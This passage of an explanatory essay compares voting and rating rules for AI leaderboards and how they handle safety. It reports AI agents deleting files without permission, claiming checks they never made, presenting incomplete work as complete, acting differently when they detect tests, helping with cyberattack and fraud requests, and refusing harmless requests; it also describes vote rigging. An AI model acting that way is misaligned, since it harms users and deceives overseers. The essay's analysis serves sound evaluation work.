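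This happens because dropping ties makes a balanced schedule uneven. Each of the three pairs met on eight problems, but only five, eight and three of those battles had a winner. P's record now depends heavily on its battles with R, two of which it lost. Q has fewer remaining battles with R and won all of them, so the fit rates Q's record slightly higher.

Counting each tie as half a win gives every pair the same number of comparisons again. The totals are then 10.5 for P, 9 for Q and 4.5 for R, so Bradley-Terry must put P first. Repeating the eight problems any number of times leaves both results unchanged, so enlarging the test in this way would not make the two versions agree.

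The real competitions show a milder form of this effect. Plain Bradley-Terry, which leaves out ties, reproduced the exact order of average accuracy in only one of the four, while a version that includes ties reproduced it in all four. Two leaderboards labeled Bradley-Terry can therefore produce different rankings from the same votes. On Arena, as described earlier, removing ties changed the order near the top only slightly, but a 5-point difference is close to first place's lead there in November 2026.

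### Nine Chatbot Arena models, counted by hand

Lanctot and colleagues published the vote margins between the nine lowest-ranked models in the 2023 Chatbot Arena data. They name three of the models, and the other six can be identified from their Copeland scores. The models are long out of date, but they are a useful test because several were close in quality and the votes came from real users.

| Model | Copeland score within the group | Votes won minus votes lost |
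|---|---|---|
| GPT4All 13B Snoozy | 7 | +35 |
| RWKV-4 Raven 14B | 6.5 | +147 |
| OpenAssistant Pythia 12B | 6 | +210 |
| Alpaca 13B | 5.5 | +239 |
| ChatGLM 6B | 4 | −39 |
| FastChat-T5 3B | 4 | −5 |
| StableLM 7B | 2 | −144 |
| Dolly v2 12B | 1 | −207 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0 | −236 |

No model in this group beat all the others. GPT4All came closest, with majorities over seven of its eight rivals, but it lost to ChatGLM by two votes. It beat RWKV, also by two votes, and RWKV beat ChatGLM by 20, so the three models form a cycle.

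Copeland, ranked pairs and Kemeny-Young all put GPT4All first. To do this, the last two only have to override ChatGLM's two-vote win over GPT4All. The maximal lottery gives GPT4All a probability of 83.3% and RWKV and ChatGLM 8.3% each. Ranking by total votes won minus votes lost puts Alpaca first and GPT4All fourth. Alpaca beat Dolly by 87 votes and LLaMA by 67, whereas GPT4All beat no model by more than 13.

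That total is a poor measure of quality when some pairs have more battles than others. A margin of 13 votes could come from a 53 to 40 result (a 57% win rate) or a 17 to 4 result (81%). GPT4All's margins may be small because its results were close or because it had few battles. The published margins don't include the number of battles in each pair, so we can't tell from them which model had the best average win rate or which one a Bradley-Terry fit would rank first.

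The majorities in this group are also fragile. Deleting two or three votes from the log of 33,000 conversations could change the leader or replace the cycle with a Condorcet winner. Deleting two of GPT4All's wins over RWKV would make them tie. GPT4All's Copeland score would then drop to 6.5 and RWKV's would rise to 7, putting RWKV in first place. Deleting three of ChatGLM's wins over GPT4All would instead make GPT4All the Condorcet winner.

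### Which rule predicts new results best?

Another way to compare rules is to test how well their rankings predict results that weren't used to produce them. Lanctot and colleagues did this with 31,049 games of Diplomacy between human players. They ranked the players using about 28,000 of the games, then counted how many pairs of players finished in the opposite order in the other 3,000. They repeated this for 50 random splits. Copeland's rankings had significantly fewer pairs in the wrong order than Elo's, and Borda's had significantly more.

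In their 2025 paper on Soft Condorcet Optimization, however, Copeland and Elo tied at 8.34 wrong pairs out of 21 per game. Copeland has no settings to adjust, so its errors should stay about the same on the same games. The gap must have changed because the researchers fitted Elo differently or used different games. In the 2025 paper, they fitted Elo to all the results at once, while the earlier paper describes repeated updates with a fixed K. The most likely explanation is that Elo was better fitted in the 2025 paper.

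Copeland's early advantage may also have little to do with majorities. The data cover 52,958 players who took part in about four games each, so almost all pairs had never met. The formula in the 2023 paper counts a pair with no result as a tie and gives each player half a point. A newcomer who wins one game, beating six rivals, therefore scores only 3 points more than a player with no games, while a regular can build up a much larger lead. The rule thus limits how far a short record can raise a player's score, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit with no penalty pushes an unbeaten newcomer's score towards infinity.

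Borda did badly for a similar reason, because it adds up points without dividing by the number of games, which favors players who played more. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that the uneven number of games per player could have affected the results, and say they left it uncorrected to be fair to Elo, which doesn't correct for it either. The Diplomacy test is therefore better evidence about how the rules perform on very sparse data than about which definition of the best player is right.

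### How the rule compares with noise

In the maths competitions, chance affected the rankings more than the choice among most rules did. With all 80 attempts per problem, changing the rule reversed about four to six of the 190 pairs of models on average. With one attempt per problem, even the best-performing rule disagreed with the 80-attempt ranking on about 13 to 21 pairs. Someone with a small testing budget would usually gain more from extra attempts than from a different rule, unless the rule is an outlier like minimax.

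Changing the judge or the tasks can also affect the ranking more than changing the rule does. Wang and Deng's three rules gave the same order for all 28 pairs of competitors, but replacing their judge with Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed two pairs. Ranking the competitors on random sets of 25 tasks instead of all 120 reversed between two and three pairs on average. GPT-5.5 stayed first in all 300 samples of 100 tasks, but this is weaker evidence of a stable lead than it seems because any two such samples share at least 80 tasks. Its confidence interval also overlapped that of the human-made dashboards.

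In *Game Arena*'s chess results, the winner changed with the starting position, even though the aggregation rule stayed the same. Gemini 3 Pro led Gemini 3 Flash by 1325 to 1297 in games from the normal starting position, but Flash led by 1263 to 1253 in games from 20 common openings. Each pair of models played only 40 games in each version, and the intervals extend roughly 100 points on either side of each score, so chance alone could explain the reversal.

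Text Arena has far more votes, but its leaders are also much closer together. In early September 2026 the top two models were 2 points apart, which predicts a 50.3% win rate for the leader. By 22 November the gap was 7 points, which predicts 51.0%. An operator needs about 9,600 battles between the two models to measure a direct win rate near 50% to within one percentage point, and well over 100,000 to detect a 2-point gap. The average pair in Text Arena has about 100 battles, which leaves an uncertainty of about ten percentage points either way.

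Unless the two leaders have met unusually often, we can't tell from their direct votes whether the first-place model is also the Condorcet winner. Bradley-Terry estimates the gap between them more precisely because it also uses their battles with other models, which is also why its winner can differ from the Condorcet winner. In the study of 1.8 million Arena votes, even the small correction for related models moved some scores by as much as 8 points, more than the gap between first and second place in November.

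### How few votes decide first place

Confidence intervals describe what would happen if the operator collected a new random set of votes. A harsher test finds the smallest set of existing votes whose removal changes the winner. Huang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Bradley-Terry rankings in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. On one set of about 57,000 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes changed the top model. On MT-Bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written prompts, changing the top model required removing around 3% of the votes.

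These are worst cases because the researchers choose to remove the votes that most affect the ranking. Removing two random votes would almost never change the winner. The finding matters more when someone can choose the votes, as when a developer or its supporters try to influence a ranking, or when an operator has to make a debatable decision about which votes to filter out.

By a rough calculation, deleting around 90 of the leader's wins would erase its 7-point lead on Text Arena in November 2026. That is about 0.001% of the nine million votes behind the ranking. The leader's interval of ±10 points is about what 4,600 evenly matched battles would produce. With that many battles, deleting one win over an equally strong model would lower the leader's score by about 0.075 points, so it would take around 90 deletions to lower it by 7. Fewer deletions would be enough if the wins were over the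 second-place model, because each one would also raise that model's score.

Deleting a vote usually has no effect on Copeland scores, because it doesn't change which model has the majority. But when a majority rests on one or two votes, as in the nine-model group, a single deletion can change a model's score by half a point and move it past several others. Under Bradley-Terry, every deletion changes the scores, but only slightly when each model has thousands of battles.

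## What should a safety evaluation demand of its rule?

Naming the wrong winner on a chat leaderboard usually costs users little, because the leading models are so close. A safety ranking can affect which model a bank or a hospital allows to act on its systems, so its operator has more reason to settle in advance how the rule should behave. Voting theorists express such demands as properties that a rule either has or lacks. Four of them matter most here:

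- *Condorcet consistency*: a model that beats every rival by a majority comes first.
- *Clone-proofness*: extra versions of a model can't move first place into or out of its family.
- *Population consistency*: if two groups of voters each choose the same winner, the merged group chooses it too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the order of two models depends only on the votes between those two.

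Almost no rule satisfies the last demand as stated, so the table uses a weaker version, in which removing a model that didn't win must not change the winner.

| Rule | Condorcet consistency | Clone-proofness | Population consistency | Removing a loser never changes the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | Yes | Mostly: clones can leave no winner | Yes | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No | No |
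| Borda | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bradley-Terry | No | No | On a balanced schedule | No |
| Online Elo | No | No | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes, for whole lotteries | Yes, for models with zero probability |

Lanctot and colleagues list the first three properties for Copeland, Borda, ranked pairs and maximal lotteries. They add that maximal lotteries satisfy a form of independence. The other entries follow from the definitions or from the earlier examples.

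Condorcet's rule does so well only because it produces no winner when no model beats every other. A model that beats every rival still does so after one of them is removed, and a model that has a majority over each rival in two groups also has a majority over each when the groups are merged. If someone enters an exact copy of the winner and the two tie, there is no longer a Condorcet winner, but a model from another family can't take first place.

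Clone-proofness is the most important property for a safety evaluation, because developers decide how many versions of a model to enter and benefit from the result. The other properties mostly concern changes that evaluators make, such as pooling two datasets or removing a model.

### Why no rule has everything

In the cycle of 20 voters described earlier, A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A by 11 votes to 9. If a rule names A the winner, removing B leaves only C's majority over A, so C wins. If it names B, removing C makes A the winner, and if it names C, removing A makes B the winner. Any rule that names a single winner, and follows the majority when only two models are left, must therefore change its winner in some cases when a losing model is removed.

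The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general theorem in 1951. It covers rules that turn every possible set of voters' rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. If such a rule puts X above Y whenever every voter does, and its order of X and Y depends only on how voters order those two (a condition called independence), then it must follow one particular voter, whatever everyone else thinks. Nobody wants a leaderboard like that, so every operator gives up one of the other conditions. Bradley-Terry and Borda violate independence. Plain majority voting satisfies it but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

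Giving up independence creates a practical problem once safety tests start to disqualify models. In the five-voter example, suppose B fails a test and the operator removes it from the list. If B's old battles still count, Bradley-Terry puts A first. If the operator deletes them too, C beats A by 3 votes to 2. The order of A and C would then depend on whether the operator keeps the battles of a model that nobody is allowed to use. Arena keeps the battles of delisted models in its calculation, so an operator that copied its method would face this choice. Under Copeland or ranked pairs, C comes first either way.

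Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A measured failure rate contains more information than a ranking, and it doesn't change when a competitor enters or leaves.

### Merging two groups

The earlier example with English- and Chinese-speaking voters proves that Condorcet consistency and population consistency conflict. With the models in those nine votes relabelled A, B and C, Group 1 has two voters for each of the rankings A-C-B, C-B-A and B-A-C. Group 2 has two voters for A-B-C and one for B-A-C.

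| Pair | Group 1 | Group 2 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 to 4 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 5 |
| A against C | 4 to 2 | 3 to 0 | 7 to 2 |
| B against C | 2 to 4 | 3 to 0 | 5 to 4 |

Group 1 is a perfect cycle in which every model is in the same position, so a rule that treats models alike must declare a three-way tie. A beats both rivals in group 2. Population consistency then requires A to win the merged vote, since it is the only model that comes first in both groups. But B beats both rivals by 5 to 4 in the merged vote, so Condorcet consistency requires B to win.

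A tie-break doesn't remove the conflict. If it picks C in group 1, we can replace group 2 with two voters who rank the models C-A-B and one who ranks them A-C-B. C then wins in both groups, but A beats both rivals by 5 to 4 when the groups merge. Group 1 is symmetric across the models, so the same construction works whichever model the tie-break favours. Young and Levenglick, whom Lanctot and colleagues cite, established the conflict for deterministic rules in 1978.

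A safety evaluator may well care more about population consistency than majorities. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two government institutes that test AI for safety, ran the same data-leak scenarios through separate testing systems. If two such institutes found the same agent safest, a combined report that recommended a different one would be hard to defend.

Measured failure rates can go wrong in a similar way if the models don't face the same tests. Suppose one institute uses hard requests and another uses easy ones:

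| | Hard requests | Easy requests | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's failures | 30 of 300 (10%) | 1 of 100 (1%) | 31 of 400 (7.8%) |
| B's failures | 12 of 100 (12%) | 6 of 300 (2%) | 18 of 400 (4.5%) |

A is safer at both institutes but looks worse in the pooled figures because it faced three times as many hard requests as B. Giving both models the same mix of requests fixes this, as does averaging the two institutes' rates instead of pooling the failures.

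### Should a safety decision involve a lottery?

Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict because they assign probabilities to the models instead of choosing a single winner. If two groups produce the same lottery, the merged group produces it too. This guarantee doesn't apply to the nine-voter example, because group 1 gives each model a probability of one third and group 2 gives A a probability of 1. The merged lottery gives B a probability of 1 without violating the guarantee, but A's developer would still have reason to object, since A was the sole winner in one group and a joint winner in the other.

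A decision made by lottery is also hard to justify. An official who approves a model for use in hospitals must give reasons, and an injured patient wouldn't accept a random draw as one.

The probabilities could instead set the share of requests each model handles. In the lottery for the 20 voters, A would handle 4/7 of requests, B 1/7 and C 2/7. If C gives dangerous help on 2% of its requests and A and B never do, the mixture gives dangerous help on about 0.6% of requests. A mixture's expected failure rate can't be lower than that of its safest member. Mixing can still reduce the damage from a single flaw, because an attack that works on one model may not work on the others. That is a reason to use several models that have all passed a safety test, but their shares don't have to come from votes.

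An evaluator can build safety into the lottery itself. Ma and colleagues let the evaluator subtract a cost for each model from the payoffs. They intended this for running costs, but the same term could penalise unsafe behaviour. Among the 20 voters, C beats A by 10 percentage points. A penalty of 15 points on C turns this into a 5-point loss, and A, which also beats B, gets all the probability. Choosing the penalty is difficult because someone must decide how many points of popularity a model should lose for a dangerous answer.

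### What a win rate hides

A rule could have all four properties and still rank an unsafe model first. Its only input is which model won each battle, so losing with a dull poem counts the same as losing with instructions for making a poison.

Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles against opponents of average strength. It then starts giving dangerous help in 2% of its battles and loses all of them, while its win rate in the rest stays at 60%. Its overall win rate falls to 0.98 × 60%, or 58.8%.

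| Battles with dangerous help | Win rate | Fall on the Elo scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 59.994% | 0.04 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.94% | 0.4 points |
| 1 in 50 | 58.8% | 9 points |

Even the largest of these falls is smaller than the ±10 points of uncertainty around Text Arena's leader in November 2026. It could move a leading model out of first place, but not much further down, because the gap between first and 20th place that Hays and colleagues found corresponds to about 56 points. The rarer failures would have no visible effect on the rating. Yet a model that gives dangerous help once in 10,000 requests does so 100 times a day if it handles a million requests a day.

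Rules that count majorities are even less sensitive. If the model wins 60% of its battles against every rival, it remains the Condorcet winner until it gives dangerous help in one battle in six. Copeland, ranked pairs and maximal lotteries would all keep it in first place up to that point.

### How voters treat refusals

This calculation assumes that voters punish dangerous help. But on an open leaderboard, the voter is the person who made the request, and may be pleased to get what they asked for. If the model wins that 2% of battles instead of losing them, its win rate rises to 60.8% and it gains about 6 points. A more careful model that refuses and loses them all falls by 9 points. The difference of about 14 points is twice the lead that first place held in November 2026.

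Voters seem to dislike refusals. Stefan Pasch studied nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025). Refusals on ethical grounds won significantly less often than ordinary answers, and less often than refusals in which a model said it lacked the technical ability. Voters were more forgiving when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, or when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request.

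Some of this penalty is deserved, because models also refuse harmless requests. A vote against a refusal doesn't show whether the model was overcautious or the voter wanted something dangerous. An evaluator needs to know which requests a model should refuse before interpreting the votes.

Some voters may also have a stake in the result. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) improved models' ranks with only hundreds of rigged votes in a simulation with about 1.7 million past votes (*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*).

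### How safety leaderboards combine their results

Operators of safety leaderboards mostly measure failures directly instead of asking for votes. For its October 2026 Alignment Index, Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. The failures it found included deleting files without permission and claiming to have made checks that were never made. IT之家 reports that the index also covers attributing statements or facts to the wrong source.

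Arena keeps its alignment ranking separate from its ability rankings, and they order the models differently. In the preliminary alignment ranking, according to IT之家, several OpenAI models were near the top and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol among the highest scorers. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, Opus 5.5 was second and the highest-ranked version of GPT-6.1 Sol was thirteenth. The coding index combines four signals (task completion, praise against complaints, response to corrections, and reliability in running commands), none of which directly measures unauthorised actions. Averaging the two rankings would require a numerical weight for how much good code offsets an unauthorised action, such as deleting a file.

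The data-leak tests also support separating the scores. None of the three agents that Singapore AISI and Korea AISI tested was fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. Agents that completed a task had often looked at information they didn't need, or disclosed it to the wrong recipient. The institutes conclude that evaluators should assess ability and data handling separately.

The method Arena published for its general agent ranking in June 2026 avoids several weaknesses of pairwise rules. Arena randomly assigns a model to each session and records outcomes such as whether the user approved the work. A model's score on each signal is the difference between its average outcome and the average for a uniform mix of all the models. Adding a weak sibling changes that mix but shifts every score equally, so the other models stay in the same order. A developer could still benefit from luck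 by entering several copies of a model.

Arena then averages the signals, and the choice of signals matters as much as the formula. The first version used five: users' approval, their praise or complaints, how well the agent carried out corrections, recovery from command errors, and calls to tools that don't exist. Arena also noticed agents presenting incomplete work as complete, which it calls bluffing. None of the five signals measured this directly, and a user who believed the work was complete might well have approved it.

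On 3 December 2026 Arena published another ranking, this one of how often agents carry out dangerous requests. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) that Arena drew on 180,000 real conversations to pick 735 requests that a model should refuse. The requests involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Fifteen open-weight models tried each request five times in an environment with no internet connection, and other models judged whether the fifteen had helped.

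| Model | Runs in which it helped | Requests it helped with at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | About 15% | 28.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 3.6% | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.4% | |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 44.2% | 68.3% |

The last column is closer to what matters if an attacker can ask again. It also shows that the failures are concentrated on certain requests. MiniMax M3.1 Flash refused nearly a third of the requests all five times and helped in about 65% of its runs on the others. If it had a 44.2% chance of helping with every request, about 95% of requests would have succeeded at least once.

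The final answer isn't always a good measure of safety either. According to 凤凰网, in 29.5% of cases a model had already acted once before it ended by refusing. Models that began by using a tool went on to help 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that replied in words first. The ranking, which Arena calls a preview, leaves out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

Two older projects score models differently. HELM Safety, launched by Stanford researchers in 2024, averages a model's results on five safety benchmarks. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives grades instead of ranks. In its first version, also from 2024, a model earned the top grade if fewer than 0.1% of its answers broke the rules. The lower grades depended on how its violations compared with a reference system's, and "Poor" meant more than three times as many.

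Averages can hide serious weaknesses. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes an index based partly on the requirements of the EU's AI Act, with grade B for scores of 65 to 79 and grade D, "Poor", for scores below 50. The overall scores match plain averages of the three component scores listed for each model:

| Model | Component scores | Overall score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59, 100, 68 | 76 | B |
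| GPT-5.4 | 60, 100, 64 | 75 | B |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48, 96, 68 | 71 | B |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 48, 87, 64 | 66 | B |
| Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent | 50, 68, 63 | 60 | C |

Four models with an overall B, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, have a component score that would count as "Poor" by itself. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent comes last overall but has no score that low.

A formula that takes severity into account can have the same effect. *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a Princeton leaderboard for agents that handle airline customers, gives its top agent an overall safety score of 1.00, although its score for harm is only 0.50. The published figures fit this formula, apart from rounding:

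overall = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

The top agent has a compliance score of 0.99, so it loses only 0.01 × 0.50, or 0.005. Even with the worst possible harm score of zero, it would still have 0.99 overall and share first place. Multiplying how often failures happen by how bad they are is a sensible way to estimate average damage, but it suits failures like late refunds better than failures that should never happen.

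### Pass or fail before ranking

An evaluator can rank only the models that pass a safety test. Unlike a vote, this can end without a winner. Allowing models to help with at most 3% of dangerous requests would have excluded all 15 models in Arena's December test, and a 5% limit would have left only Inkling 2 Small. Each model passes or fails on its own record, so a developer can't help one pass by also entering a weaker model.

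A model that refuses everything would pass the safety test, but users would vote it to the bottom of the later ranking. The evaluator should also either choose a rule under which the excluded models can't affect the order of the rest, or refit the scores without those models' battles.

The main objection is that it takes many tests to show that a failure is rare. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 requests therefore takes about 3,000 tests, and less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Even a perfect record on Arena's 735 dangerous requests would show only that the failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below about 0.4%.

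Models near the limit pass or fail largely by luck. Suppose the limit is ten failures in 1,000 tests, and two models have true failure rates of 0.9% and 1.1%. The safer model fails the evaluation about 29% of the time, and the riskier one passes about 46% of the time. If the riskier model's developer can enter three copies, at least one passes about 84% of the time. An evaluator can lower these risks by running more tests, setting a stricter limit and restricting repeated attempts, though a stricter limit also excludes more models that are safe enough.

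Where to set the minimum is a value judgement. In the EuroSafeAI index, a minimum of 50 on every component would exclude GPT-5.3 Chat and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose lowest scores are both 49, but keep Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent, whose lowest score is 50. A one-point difference is a poor reason to approve one product and reject another. Developers also get no reward for improving beyond the minimum unless the later ranking takes safety into account.

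A pass may not carry over to real use, either. Arena argued in its funding announcement, quoted by IT之家, that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI saw agents behave as if they knew they were in a simulation, and also found gaps in how automated judges interpreted the agents' actions. Tests based on real sessions reduce the problem of detection, but they can't safely include the most dangerous requests.

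### Ranking by the worst category

Another remedy is to rank each model by its lowest score in any category, so that strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. In the EuroSafeAI index, GPT-5.4 would overtake GPT-5.5 by 60 to 59. Repeating a category would shift an average but not the lowest score.

Some evidence supports averaging. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours in six categories, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation. It found a general factor behind much of the variation, meaning models good at one behaviour tend to be good at others. An average summarises that tendency reasonably well. But even the best models had gaps in particular categories, and a buyer with a specific use in mind needs to know about them.

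Chance affects the lowest score more than the average. That study has 904 scenarios for 37 behaviours, or about 24 each. If a model had exactly an 80% chance of passing any scenario, its lowest score among the 37 behaviours would typically be in the low sixties by chance alone. With six categories of about 150 scenarios, its lowest score would be about 76%. Broad categories make the result more reliable, but they can hide a single bad behaviour in a category that scores well overall.

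The rule also treats all categories as equally important, even though a score of 60 for protecting privacy and a score of 60 for refusing to help with weapons are not equally worrying. It ignores the rest of a model's record, so Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent would rank above DeepSeek V4 Flash by 50 to 48 despite scoring 28 points lower on another component. An evaluator could set a separate minimum for each category, but those minimums would be thresholds, with the same problems as other thresholds.

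A less drastic option is to show each model's weakest area next to its overall score. *Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations*, a public leaderboard that tests 37 behaviours in six categories, has a "Weak Spot" column beside each model's pass rate and score. Readers can then decide how much that weakness matters for their use. A weakness in privacy, for example, may matter for a clinic but hardly at all for a game. This works less well if readers look only at the ranks.

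### Naming several possible winners

When the votes don't determine a single winner, an evaluator can report every model that could reasonably be ranked first. In the five-voter example, that would be both A and C. On a live leaderboard, the list could include every model whose confidence interval is consistent with first place and every model in a cycle at the top.

The method of Ma and colleagues produces such a set. The set's size depends partly on λ, a setting that controls a penalty on concentrated probabilities. With no costs in the game, their formula implies that a Condorcet winner is the only winner if it beats every rival by a margin of at least λ, so the evaluator chooses how large a lead is required by setting λ. If λ is 0.05, a model with a 60% win rate against every rival is the only winner, because its margin is 0.20. A model that wins only 51% against its closest rival has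 a margin of 0.02 and shares first place.

The obvious objection to a list is that it may not exclude any model. In the cycle of 20 voters, it includes all three, even B, which had a probability of only 1/7. With a high enough λ, every model on a leaderboard wins, and every developer can advertise that. Buyers who need one model still have to choose, and may fall back on price or a familiar name.

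A list of possible winners can also include a popular but dangerous model, because votes can fail to reflect safety. The list is more useful if it contains only models that have passed the safety tests. When votes can't separate those models, the evaluator can order them by measured failure rate if the tests are large enough to show a difference.
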